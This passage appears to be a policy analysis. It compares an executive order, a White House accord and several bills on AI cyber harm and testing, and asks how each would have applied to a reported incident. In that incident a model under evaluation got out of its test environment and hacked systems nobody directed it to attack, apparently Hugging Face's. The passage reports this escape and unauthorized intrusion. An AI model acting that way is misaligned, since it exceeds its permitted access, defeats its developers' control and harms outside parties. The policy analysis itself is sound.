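| Measure | Does it name cyber harm? | Does it cover internal testing? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, as the only test for covered models | Only if a developer volunteers a model that is still in development | Signed June 2 |
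| White House accord | Yes, including unintended hacking | Yes, as a promise | Signed September 29, without legal force |
| June export letter | Not as the stated ground, according to published accounts | Only access by foreign employees | Withdrawn June 30 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, both cyber weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Not enacted; Trahan is revising it |
| Senate draft | Not in the published accounts | Apparently not | Not enacted |
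| Warner's SAFE AI Act | Not in Crowell & Moring's summary | Unclear | Not enacted |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, unauthorized cyberattacks | Yes, at every stage of a model's life | In committee |

The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the intrusion within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control of a model. The Act probably wouldn't have led to an emergency order before the intrusion, because the Secretary would have needed to know about the evaluation and show that it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

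The audits might have done more, because an auditor could have asked whether OpenAI's test environment was properly isolated, and the bill explicitly extends audits to internal use. But existing developers would have a year to hire an auditor after the department licensed the first one. If the department took all 180 days to write its licensing rules, that deadline would fall at least 18 months after enactment.

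The accord took effect immediately and commits OpenAI and the other signers to controls that should prevent such an intrusion. But a company under pressure to finish a test could break its promise without legal penalty.

The executive order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This helps against deliberate misuse, but it is poorly suited to cases where an AI agent attacks a system that nobody told it to attack, because prosecutors would usually have to prove that a person intended the break-in.

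Civil lawsuits may work better in that case. Crowell & Moring reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation, and the risk of paying it would give developers a reason to isolate their tests. Neither bill would let the government stop a test before an agent got out.
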